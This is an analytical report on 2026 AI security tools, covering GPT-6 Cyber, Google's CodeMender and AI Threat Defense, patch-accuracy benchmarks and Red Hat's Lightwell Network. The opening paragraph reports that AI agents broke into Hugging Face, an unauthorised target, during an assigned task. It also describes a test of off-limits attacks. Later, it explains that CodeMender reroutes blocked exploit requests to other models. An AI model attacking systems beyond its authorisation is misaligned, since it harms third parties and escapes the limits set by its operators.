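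OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only what the researcher has authorised. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that surrounds a difficult target with easy ones that are off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden system in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions and in none with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs without the instructions. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

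OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the top level of its risk scale, and initially gave access only to selected Red customers. Meanwhile, it has widened access to its other tools. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, and it aims to use this up within six months. More than 35 partner products and services also include the models. A regional hospital left out of Glasswing could therefore get help through a subsidy or a supplier.

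### Google's claim about other providers

When Google launched AI Threat Defense, deSouza wrote that other model providers just give security teams a "massive, unprioritized list" of alerts, while Google delivers prioritised fixes. He named no provider in the post, but OpenAI had launched Daybreak 16 days earlier.

Google's claim was wrong about Daybreak when Google made it. In its documentation from that month, OpenAI promised "ranked results, evidence, and suggested patch options". *Codex Security setup* tells customers to edit the threat model so that the ranking suits their business. According to DIGIT, the potential uses described at the May launch included ranking a backlog by severity, impact or exploitability and having agents open pull requests. Anthropic's customers were also already patching flaws with Claude Security. By June, OpenAI was displaying the logo of Wiz, the cloud-security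 company that supplies the risk ranking in Google's platform, among those of Daybreak's partners and customers.

The documentation shows that Daybreak ranks flaws, but not how well. In OpenAI's sprint, the early severity labels were too broad and changed with the instructions the agents received. The company had to rewrite its criteria, have people check samples and stop sending findings to teams until it could remove duplicates more reliably. A customer without the staff to do this might well have ended up with a list much like the one deSouza described.

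Google has a stronger case when it comes to the information used in the ranking. Wiz monitors running systems, so it can detect whether a flawed program is reachable from the internet and what data an attacker could get from it. Codex Security starts from the code, and in May customers had to supply much of the missing context by editing the threat model. OpenAI's later Defense Factory design adds records of cloud systems and their owners, but the customer has to connect them. deSouza offers no test of whether Google's extra context improves the order of repairs.

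## CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws

CodeMender writes the patches in Google AI Threat Defense. Google Cloud also offers it separately to customers who only want to scan and fix their own software.

### From research project to product

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, introduced CodeMender in October 2025. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that the agent had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

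The agent ran on Gemini Deep Think models and used many of the same tools as human security researchers, including fuzzing. It used static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which examines it as it runs. It also used differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results, and SMT solvers, which work out mathematically whether any input could meet a given set of conditions. These tools helped CodeMender trace a flaw to its cause. In one example, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements as it read a file.

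A second model, acting as a critic, compared the original code with the patched code to find changes in behaviour. If it found any, CodeMender revised the patch.

CodeMender also rewrote code that had no known flaw. In parts of libwebp, an image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert checks against buffer overflows. Attackers had used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner doing anything. Popa and Flynn argue that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, impossible to exploit. An attacker might still be able to crash the program, which is much less serious than taking over the phone.

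Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, so the 72 fixes are the joint work of CodeMender and its reviewers. Popa and Flynn didn't report how many patches the reviewers threw out or how many the maintainers rejected, so nobody can calculate an error rate. They planned to publish technical papers in the following months. In *SoK*, a November 2026 survey of AI security research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) still date their evidence on CodeMender to October 2025.

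*Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) announced the public preview of CodeMender, which Google Cloud opened on July 21, 2026. Customers' own developers now do the reviewing.

### Find, verify and fix

CodeMender has two parts, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*. The agent runs on Google's servers and does the reasoning. A client on the customer's machine reads files and runs commands for the agent. To check whether a patch compiles, for example, the client compiles the code and sends back the output. A developer controls the work with three main commands: find, verify and fix.

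"Find" scans the code for likely flaws, or the developer can import a list from another scanner. According to an August version of Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI*, the scan by default skips folders that usually hold third-party libraries. This makes scans faster and cheaper, but they don't report flaws in the libraries in those folders. The scan also ignores many configuration files and scripts unless the customer adds them, which Google highly recommends.

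"Verify" is meant to remove false alarms. CodeMender builds the program, writes an exploit and runs it to confirm that the flaw is real. False alarms are common enough in AI scanning that Google developed a separate open-source harness, Mantis, to reduce them, according to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026).

A failed exploit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The flaw may be real but hard to exploit, or the program may not build properly in the test environment. When the sandbox (an isolated environment for running risky code) is on, CodeMender blocks internet access by default, so a build that needs to download libraries fails unless the developer has already downloaded them or allowed internet access.

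Safeguards in Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon can also block requests to write exploits. CodeMender then retries with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a restricted security model, or with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash if the customer lacks access to Flash Cyber. The exploit may therefore be written by a weaker model than the one the customer chose.

CodeMender runs exploits against a test build, so a successful exploit doesn't establish that an attacker could reach the flaw in the live program. The live program may sit behind other defences, and CodeMender relies on Wiz for information about them.

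"Fix" goes through four steps, according to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*:

1. The agent writes a candidate patch.
2. The client applies it to a copy of the source code.
3. The client runs the customer's build command, which should compile the program and run its tests.
4. The client runs the exploit again to check that it no longer works.

Step 3 catches patches that don't compile or that break something the customer already tests for. Tests that never run the patched code will pass no matter what the patch does to it. Step 4 catches patches that don't stop the attack, but it tries only one exploit, and an attacker may be able to reach the same flaw another way.

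According to Google Cloud's product page, *Protect codebases at machine speed*, a model then judges whether the patched program still behaves as intended. This could catch damage that the tests miss, but the model can be wrong. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of real security fixes on which an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases.

It is unclear how much of the 2025 research system the product includes. The product page mentions program analysis, but the four documented steps include neither fuzzing nor differential testing of the patch.

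By default, CodeMender's client asks the developer for confirmation before it changes each file, and Google promises that CodeMender will not commit a patch to the customer's repository without a developer's approval. Customers can turn off the confirmations, which makes sense in an automated pipeline, but the review before the commit is then the only human check.

### How often AI-written patches are wrong

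Independent research suggests that this review is very important. The studies below tested agents similar to CodeMender, not CodeMender itself, but one study included two models that CodeMender can use.

AI-written patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), a paper on a competition run by the US defence research agency in which automated systems found and patched flaws, includes a manual review of patches that had passed all such checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got 20 of 53 wrong, and MultiRetrieval, an agent from one of the competing teams, got 26 of 57 wrong. More accurate systems had error rates of 16–21%. One faulty patch removed a call that freed memory, so the program slowly leaked it. Another fixed the code that called a faulty memory function but did not fix the function itself.

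*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test run in September, covered 11 agents and 213 flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. Models may remember developers' patches for old flaws. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' own. Shen and colleagues therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the code around them. They also chose flaws whose cause lay outside the chain of functions running when the program crashed, so an agent couldn't find the right place just by reading the crash report.

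For each flaw, the researchers used fuzzing to generate more inputs that triggered the same crash, as well as harmless inputs. To count as correct, a patch had to stop all the crashes, pass the project's tests and give the same results on the harmless inputs as a reference patch they had checked by hand.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all the crashes | Preserved behaviour | Fully correct |
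|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |

CodeMender re-runs the original exploit in step 4, and this check is closest to the test in the first column of results. Gemini 3.5 Flash, CodeMender's default model in August, stopped the original crash in 166 of the 213 tasks, but 72 of those patches were wrong in some other way. CodeMender's test run would have caught some of the 72, and its judge might have caught more.

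In 39 of the 72, the model had added a check near where the program crashed without covering other routes to the same flaw. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. A mistake in mruby's compiler could make a program read memory it shouldn't. The developers corrected the compiler, while Codex added a check where the program had crashed. This stopped that crash, but a similar operation on arrays could still trigger the flaw. Other agents deleted the feature that contained the flaw, or rejected valid input as well as malicious input.

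Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 44.1% to 46.4%. All 11 agents failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

CodeMender might do better than these results. The Gemini models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and Google says CodeMender's harness produces better fixes than a model alone. But a specialised harness does not guarantee better fixes. Buttercup and RoboDuck, two systems built for the DARPA competition, solved 42.7% and 29.6% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 59.2% in Codex. Their designers built them around older models, however, whereas Google keeps updating CodeMender. PatchBench's code and tasks are public, so Google could settle the question by publishing CodeMender's results on it.

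The tasks were also harder than average. In the earlier benchmark, developers fixed the flaw outside the chain of functions that led to the crash in only 92 of 300 cases. PatchBench's results are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail on an ordinary flaw.

Some bad patches are very hard for automatic checks to catch. *DeepDiff* (2026) gives an example from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The patched program builds, passes the developers' tests and no longer crashes on the attack. But it avoids the crash by rejecting every valid name it receives, so the feature no longer works, and no existing test checks that behaviour. Among the Codex patches in PatchBench, 18 passed every check except the comparison of results on harmless inputs, and all 18 were wrong. In CodeMender, the judge and then the developer would have to catch patches like these.

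#### The 1Password dispute

The most widely reported figure is much worse than PatchBench's. In August, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that only 26% of AI-written patches removed the flaw without causing other problems. The underlying paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws, one of them in Google's own Gemini CLI. The researchers chose flaws that needed complicated fixes. They also gave the models varying information, some of it wrong, and used the same two models to grade the patches.

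Trail of Bits reviewed the data and disagreed. According to Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the study didn't use the models' highest reasoning settings. After excluding cases where the model appeared to have used the official fix, it found that 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

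Neither number is a good estimate of how many patches were correct. The 26% comes from just six flaws and partly measures how models respond to bad instructions. The 86% measures whether a patch blocks one exploit, which PatchBench found to be a much easier test than full correctness. Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument because the 1Password paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, a project Trail of Bits works on with OpenAI. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026), who once worked at Trail of Bits, found arithmetic errors in the 1Password paper and missing references to earlier work. PatchBench is stronger evidence than either side's figure because it covers far more flaws and checks the patches by running them.

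People write bad patches too. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. That is lower than the error rates above, but those fixes addressed different flaws, so the comparison is rough. Lbath and colleagues conclude that publicly available agents can patch real software without human help and get most patches right, though each patch is still worth checking.

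The time CodeMender saves therefore depends on how long its patches take to check. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for a complex flaw, a reviewer needs to understand the code about as well as someone writing the patch from scratch. If so, CodeMender would save little time on the hardest flaws, but it could still save a lot on simple ones, such as a missing length check, where a developer can confirm the fix in a few minutes.

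### What a patch costs

Computing costs are small by comparison. In Google Cloud's example, one command takes 14 steps and 3 minutes 42 seconds, using 40,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. The total is given as 60,000 rather than 52,000, possibly because it includes the model's internal reasoning.

The documentation doesn't give a price for this example, but Anthropic's rates for Claude Mythos Preview, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, can serve as a high reference point. At those rates, the input would cost $1.00 and the other 20,000 tokens would cost $2.50 if they all counted as output, for a total of $3.50. Finding, verifying and fixing one flaw with three commands of that size would cost $10.50. The Flash models that CodeMender uses by default should cost less, though scanning a large codebase would take far more tokens than this example.

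Measured costs for other agents are similar. The 1Password researchers paid an average of $2.11 per patch and validation cycle with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, according to SecurityBrief UK. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 on 2,343 attempts, or $2.77 each. Since only 45.3% of the attempts succeeded, each correct patch cost about $6. An hour of a developer's time costs much more, so the main expense is reviewing the patches, including the wrong ones.

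### Google's claims about models and data

At the July launch, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel described CodeMender as part of Google's "multi-model approach" and said it would support other companies' models later in the year. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* listed four models in September and ten by mid-November, some of them restricted. All were versions of Gemini. "Multi-model" is accurate in the sense that customers can choose between faster, cheaper and more capable models. But they can't yet have another company's model check Gemini's work, which might catch mistakes that Gemini models tend to share.

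Google keeps session data, which includes pieces of source code, for up to seven days so that customers can resume an interrupted scan. Customers can delete it sooner. The launch post's promise of "zero retention of source code data" is therefore not quite true. The product page now states that Google retains nothing "beyond active session data", which it encrypts.

Even seven days matters to a bank whose rules forbid storing any of its code elsewhere. Only the building, testing and exploiting happen within the customer's environment, contrary to the claim on the same page that scanning and fixing happen entirely there. The client sends file contents, flaw descriptions and proposed patches to the agent on Google's servers. Google never receives the repository as a single upload, but a full scan could send a large part of it in pieces.

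Google also promises not to train its models on customers' code and says none of its engineers can read it. Some controls that a regulated company might need were missing at launch. According to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, the features still to come included audit records and data residency, which lets customers choose the country where Google keeps their data.

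### Still in preview

CodeMender was still in preview on November 5, when Google announced new controls. Customers could run exploits in a sandbox or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is more strongly isolated. They could also require human approval before CodeMender changed files or ran commands, and limit a scan to one folder or to recently changed files, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*.

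The August set-up guide already described the sandbox and the approval prompts. The prompts were on by default but the sandbox was off, so a customer who didn't change the settings would run the agent's commands, including its exploits, directly on their own machine. The launch post, by contrast, described exploits running in an isolated sandbox. In November the overview still called the isolation optional. A cautious customer would turn on the sandbox, or use a virtual machine, before running "verify" for the first time.

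Google has published little about how well CodeMender performs. Google Cloud says it doesn't publish formal evaluations for each programming language and that results will vary outside the default languages. Most of the public evidence comes from customers and partners Google chose to quote. Scott Ponte, head of security operations at the trading company Robinhood, said CodeMender found critical flaws that Robinhood's other AI tools had missed, but didn't say how many. Palo Alto Networks, which also supplies technology for Google Cloud's firewall, called CodeMender fast and comprehensive.

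The only number comes from Thales, a French defence and technology company. Ivan Fontarensky, a technology chief in its cybersecurity business, said an early evaluation showed "the potential to reduce vulnerability discovery time by over 95%". The statement doesn't include how long discovery took before, the number of flaws or how many of them were real. Thales also supplies threat intelligence for another Google Cloud security product, so it isn't a disinterested customer. The 95% applies only to finding flaws, while Google sells CodeMender largely as a way to fix them faster. Fontarensky said people still oversee validation and repair at Thales.

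## Google AI Threat Defense as a whole

CodeMender can repair a flaw, but a company with thousands of flaws also has to decide which to repair first. In AI Threat Defense, that decision depends mostly on Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025 for $32 billion. Google completed the purchase in March 2026 (deSouza, 2026, *RSAC ’26*), two months before it launched the platform. The other parts are Google's Gemini models, consultants from its incident-response business Mandiant, and Google Security Operations, a system for detecting and investigating attacks.

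### The four steps

Google divides the work into four steps: prepare, scan and prioritize, remediate, and monitor.

**Prepare.** Wiz maps the company's applications, running systems and identities (the accounts of people and programs, and what each may do). The company can then take systems off the internet that don't need to be there, whether or not they have known flaws. The Wiz Red Agent attacks the remaining systems, much as a hired penetration tester would, to find which routes an attacker could actually use. deSouza argues that scanning code is not enough because many routes run through settings and permissions. For example, a login system may work as intended and still let a contractor's account open the payroll files.

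**Scan and prioritize.** AI models search the code for flaws, and Wiz adds information about where that code runs and what it can reach. Mandiant's advisers help turn the resulting list into a plan, including how to handle sudden surges of critical flaws, retire old products, and roll out AI-written patches without overwhelming the engineers.

To **remediate** a flaw, the Wiz Green Agent sends it to CodeMender with information about the application, and CodeMender writes and tests a patch for a developer to approve. The platform then tags the repaired library in both the source code and the live systems, and records which model wrote the patch and when. This tracking should help with a problem OpenAI had in its own security sprint, where some patches reached the code but not every running system.

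**Monitor.** Scanning code can't stop an attack already under way, as deSouza concedes, so agents in Google Security Operations investigate alerts and look for intruders. Google also supplies container images, which package a program with the components it needs to run, and rebuilds them daily so that customers start from current versions. According to Pogorelec, by November the Wiz Security Graph, the database behind the map, also received signs of break-ins on running systems.

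### Ranking by reachability and consequence

Security teams often sort flaws by a severity score from 0 to 10, which usually doesn't reflect where a particular company runs the software. Google's ranking also includes whether an attacker could reach the flaw, whether an exploit would work there, and how much it would harm the business.

Suppose a hospital has a flaw in an image library and another in its public booking site. The image flaw is rated critical, at 9.8, because it lets an attacker take over any machine that opens a malicious picture. But the hospital uses that library only on a test server, which has no network connection and holds made-up patient records. The booking flaw is rated medium, at 5.4. It lets visitors read a single settings file, which contains the password to the real patient database.

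A team ranking flaws by score would start with the image flaw. Wiz's map connects the booking site to both the internet and the patient records, so the platform should put the booking flaw first. The Red Agent could test the route by fetching the file and trying the password. The hospital could change the password and move it out of the file that afternoon, which would protect the records while CodeMender worked on a patch for the site.

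This order is reliable only if the map is accurate. If a technician connects the test server to the hospital network next month to try it on real scans, the image flaw becomes urgent even though nobody has changed any code, so Wiz keeps updating the map. Low-ranked flaws can be fixed later, but they still need fixing, because an attacker who has broken into one machine can reach others that are closed to the internet.

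Wiz thinks this kind of knowledge favours defenders. Its co-founder Yinon Costica told Computer Weekly that attackers "hopefully" know much less about a company's systems than the company does, and that defenders can share what they know with an AI model. He added that defenders have to act first. The argument is sound for a company that has connected all its systems to Wiz. It barely applies to machines that nobody has recorded, such as an old server in a branch office, and these are often unpatched.

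### Cheap models for breadth, costly ones for depth

Thorough scans are slow and expensive, so few companies could run them constantly on every system. deSouza's solution is to use light, fast models across all systems and keep frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, for systems where a flaw would do the most damage. These include any that face the internet, handle logins or hold sensitive data. In the hospital, a cheap model might check every program after every change, while a frontier model checks the booking site line by line.

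Gemini 3.8 Flash launched in September at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. The larger Gemini 4 Argon followed at $2 and $10, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Both were introductory prices. At those rates, a company could run Flash over its code twice for less than one pass with Argon, if each pass used the same number of tokens. Google warns that 3.8 Flash sometimes uses extra tokens on hard tasks, which would reduce the saving.

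A second pass is useful because a model may take a different route through the code each time. Popa and Flynn (2026) tested this on Chrome's V8 engine in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, giving three models the same number of calls. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of Flash that Google trained for security work, found 55 different confirmed flaws, compared with 47 for ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Flash Cyber found ten flaws that neither of the other models found.

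The test supports the case for cheap models, but it is weak evidence of how Google's models compare with its rivals'. By July, Opus 4.6 was no longer close to Anthropic's best model. Popa and Flynn mention that Google's models learn from large projects such as Chromium, the code on which Chrome is based. V8 is part of Chromium, so Flash Cyber may have had an advantage that it wouldn't have on a bank's private code.

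Cheap models also seem to be worse at difficult repairs. In September, Google reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 47.2% on CWE-bench, the company Collinear's test of how well models fix flaws. Argon scored 68% a month later on what appears to be the same test. This fits deSouza's advice to save the expensive models for the systems that matter most, but it also means the cheap model's patches elsewhere need more checking.

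### How much was new in May

Most of the parts, including CodeMender, existed before the launch. In March, Google was promoting Wiz's red, green and blue agents and an agent in Security Operations that investigates alerts. On April 22, it added three more agents to Security Operations and extended Wiz's coverage of rival clouds, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

On May 27, Google combined existing products into one offer with a four-step method, and promised that Wiz's map would direct CodeMender's repairs. It also named Accenture, Deloitte, Netenrich, PwC and TENEX.AI as partners to help customers adopt the platform. They assess a customer's systems, fit the agents into its development process, and can then run the platform for it. Accenture had joined CrowdStrike's rival coalition, Project QuiltWorks, a month earlier.

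The combination was unfinished. In May, deSouza wrote that customers "will be testing CodeMender", which reached public preview on July 21. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel then described the Green Agent as directing CodeMender to write and test patches, but marked Wiz's ability to start a CodeMender scan as "coming soon". Customers could therefore have Wiz send known flaws for repair, but could not yet have it choose which code to search for new ones. CodeMender was still in preview in November.

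### Cyber models and the Fairwind Program

Google has developed its models much faster than the platform around them. In July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, limiting it to governments and trusted partners. On September 2 it turned this pilot into the Fairwind Program and brought in the model's successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program already had more than 650 partners.

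Fairwind gives priority to governments and their cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and technology platforms whose software many others use. Under the rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give access only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, must track how staff use the models, and may not share or resell access. They may use the models to run authorised attack simulations, take programs apart to see how they work, and analyse malicious software.

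Fairwind is for organisations, unlike OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, so an independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software can't join alone. A regional hospital belongs to one of the favoured groups, but it needs its own security team to use the access. Wiz's Scan for Good may suit the hospital better because it looks for dangerous exposures in critical public infrastructure and fixes them for free.

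Argon went to Fairwind members at the start of October in a version without safeguards against cyber misuse. Google said that Wiz, working through Scan for Good, had used the model to find a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed it. But as Zorz pointed out, Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had patched it. Wiz had already used Argon to find a group of flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, on August 19, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026).

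Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, again to selected defenders first. The table shows the security scores that Google DeepMind published for the two models and two competitors.

| Test | Task | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in real software | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.4% | not given |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into exploits | 42.0% | 54.8% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
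| CWE-bench | Fix flaws | 68% | 71% | 68% | 67% |

Carbon came first on all three tests, but most of its advantage is in writing exploits. Its score for that is almost 13 points higher than Argon's, while its score for fixing flaws is only 3 points higher. This is awkward for a company that sells fixes and said in September that it had prioritized fixing over exploitation when training its cyber model. A model that writes better exploits still helps CodeMender confirm flaws and test patches, but it doesn't make the patches much better.

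The table leaves out competitors' specialised or restricted models, such as GPT-6 Cyber and Claude Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* that Google also ran Carbon's security tests without guardrails. Ordinary customers could get worse results because their version may refuse some of the same tasks. KIberblick objected that outsiders couldn't check Google's claims about Carbon while only defenders chosen by Google could use it.

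Google's own teams reported much larger differences. The Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than another lab's large frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the scores of 71% and 68% on CWE-bench. Chrome's flaws may be much harder than the benchmark's, or the other model may have refused many of the tasks, as newer competitors had done in one of Google's Chrome tests in July. Google didn't name the model or say how many fixes the team examined, so neither explanation can be checked.

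Wiz reported that on its own penetration-testing benchmark, 3.8 Flash Cyber had 7.5–9.7% higher recall (the share of flaws found) than other leading models, at between a fifth and a half of the cost. Google owns Wiz, so these figures also come from the seller.

Fairwind is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, but its members got only a short head start with the Gemini 4 models. Google released Argon generally on October 13, about two weeks after the first defenders got it. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Carbon was open to paying developers and businesses by November 10, also about two weeks after defenders first got it. A large company could scan a lot of code in two weeks, but testing and deploying the fixes often takes months. The more lasting benefit of membership is access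 to models with fewer safeguards.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another model on November 18. Google planned to offer a cyber version to Fairwind members within days, according to *Миллион токенов, первое место среди кодинг-агентов и $3 за миллион на входе* (Antipov, 2026). It scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, slightly above Carbon, and 70.7% on a newer version of CWE-bench.

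### Objections to the platform

The day after the launch, Montenegro and Ashley (2026), two analysts at the research firm Futurum, asked in *Can Google's AI Threat Defense Set the Pace for Enterprise Cyber Defense?* whether Google had built a platform or a "loosely connected portfolio". They thought the answer would depend on how well the parts worked together for early customers. The best evidence that it is a platform is the link between the Green Agent and CodeMender, which passes on information that a company would otherwise have to copy between separate tools. It is unclear whether this saves much time, because the customers Google quoted in July praised CodeMender but didn't describe using the whole platform.

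Montenegro and Ashley also worried about dependence on Google. Wiz covers Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Google's, and Google has committed to keeping it that way. Gemini, Security Operations, the container images and Google's coding environment, Antigravity, are more closely tied to Google. A company that runs mostly on Amazon's cloud might get a complete list of its flaws but only some of the automatic repair. However, CodeMender also runs from a command line and works with Microsoft's VS Code editor, so developers don't need to move to Antigravity.

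Google AI Threat Defense is weaker on model choice. deSouza argued in May that no single model finds everything and promised a choice of leading frontier models. In mid-November CodeMender still offered only Gemini models, so if deSouza is right, customers were missing some of the benefit of variety.

A company must also be able to show how an AI-written patch got into its software. Montenegro and Ashley want a record that links each change to the model that wrote it, the instructions given to the model and the tests the change passed, along with an updated SBOM. Google's tags cover the model and the date, which the analysts called an early step. A bank's auditor would probably ask for the other information too. The platform may also cause arguments inside the company, because it affects developers, cloud engineers and the security team, and the department that pays for it may not be the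 one that has to change its work.

Other critics objected to the restricted models. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that most organisations would not be allowed to use the new cyber model. Flynn replies that any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with the public models. This reply became stronger in the autumn, when Argon and then Carbon joined the public models, but their safeguards can still block the exploits CodeMender needs to confirm a flaw.

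The most serious gap is the lack of results, since neither Google nor its partners have published how long customers take to get a fix into their live systems, with or without the platform. deSouza promised to cut repair times "from weeks to minutes", and Flynn wrote that Fairwind members can produce patches ready for deployment in minutes. Both statements are plausible for writing and testing a patch. Google uses its cyber models on Chrome, Android, YouTube and its cloud, and reports that one of them found a critical flaw in under two hours, while such research usually takes months. That is evidence of faster discovery, but Google itself argues that discovery is no longer what holds defenders up.

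## Lightwell Network: how IBM and Red Hat patch old library versions

Lightwell Network repairs third-party libraries, which are usually kept in folders that Google's CodeMender skips by default. It was the first Project Lightwell product to go on general sale, and IBM (2026) announced the launch on July 8, six weeks after the $5 billion commitment. Subscribers receive patched copies of old library versions, so a bank whose payment program is pinned to one version can get a security fix without moving to a newer one. A second product, Clearinghouse Premier, also lets customers request particular fixes.

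FOSS Force's *Lightwell* (2026) compares the Network to a service from TuxCare, which has patched outdated software for years. Red Hat has also long backported fixes for its own products, and in February it was already running a repository of Python libraries (Red Hat, 2026). Lightwell extends this work to libraries outside Red Hat's products and uses AI models to help write the patches. FOSS Force considers TuxCare's service broader and less tied to one supplier. However, Lightwell's packages come in each programming language's standard format, so customers can keep their existing build tools.

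### From draft patch to disclosure

If a bank has pinned a Java library to version 5.3.17, the number in Red Hat's example, and someone finds a flaw in it, an AI model helps draft a patch. If the library's maintainers have already fixed the flaw in a newer version, the draft adapts their fix, and reviewers can compare the two. If the flaw is new, there is no existing fix to adapt. Red Hat uses both frontier and open models alongside engineers, according to its launch announcement.

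Red Hat's *Patch delivery lifecycle* promises that every AI-generated patch goes through automated tests and human validation before distribution. The tests check for regressions, things that used to work and no longer do.

The human check matters more here than in CodeMender, where the customer's own developers can review each patch before it enters their code. A Lightwell customer receives a finished package, although members also get the source code, so a bank with enough staff could inspect the changes itself. The high error rates in PatchBench suggest that Red Hat's reviewers will have many errors to catch, although adapting an existing fix should be easier than the tasks in that test. The lifecycle page doesn't include the share of drafts they reject.

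Red Hat then builds and digitally signs the package. The signature lets the bank's tools confirm that the package came from Red Hat and that nobody has altered it since. Red Hat puts the package in a secure repository, and the bank's build tool (the program that fetches libraries and assembles the application) can download it the next time it runs.

Red Hat also submits the patch to the upstream project, but paying members get it first, as Julio Guijarro, Red Hat's technology chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, explained in The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*. Upstream acceptance may not help anyone still on 5.3.17, because Red Hat promises in its *Scope of Coverage* to submit fixes to current projects, and the maintainers may have stopped updating the old version. If the maintainers don't accept the fix, Red Hat maintains its own until they accept an adequate one.

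The last step is disclosure. Red Hat publishes the flaw and the patch, along with data that helps security tools recognise the fix.

### Two repositories

Red Hat's *Get started* (2026), a guide from July 24, describes two repositories, Validated and Remediated. Validated holds libraries that Red Hat has rebuilt from the maintainers' unchanged code and signed. Remediated holds versions with backported security fixes.

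Rebuilding unchanged code helps protect customers from tampered files. A developer who downloads a library from a public repository usually gets a ready-built file and has to trust whoever built it. An attacker who takes over the builder's computer or account can put malicious code in the file that never appears in the public source. A package from Validated comes with a signed record of how Red Hat built it, which makes this kind of tampering much harder. The rebuild doesn't fix flaws in the source, so if 5.3.17 has a flaw, the Validated copy has it too.

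Patched packages keep the original version number and add a suffix. For Red Hat's example, the versions are:

| Version | Repository | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3.17 | Validated | The maintainers' code, unchanged |
| 5.3.17.rhlw-00001 | Remediated | The same code with Red Hat's first security patches |
| 5.3.17.rhlw-00002 | Remediated | The first patches plus a later fix |

The patches are cumulative, so a bank that skipped 00001 gets those fixes with 00002. The number isn't a count of the flaws Red Hat has fixed, because one build can contain several patches. Red Hat limits each patch to the security fix.

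Red Hat's later guide, *Configure your Python build tool to use the Lightwell Network repository*, adds a third repository called Predisclosure, presumably for fixes to flaws that are still secret. Packages in Predisclosure have a longer suffix.

### What the customer has to change

To get access, the customer creates a service account, which gives its build tool a username and password, and adds Red Hat's repository to the tool's settings. For Gradle, a common Java build tool, Red Hat tells customers to list its repository above Maven Central, the main public source of Java libraries, so that patched versions take priority. The application's code should need little or no change.

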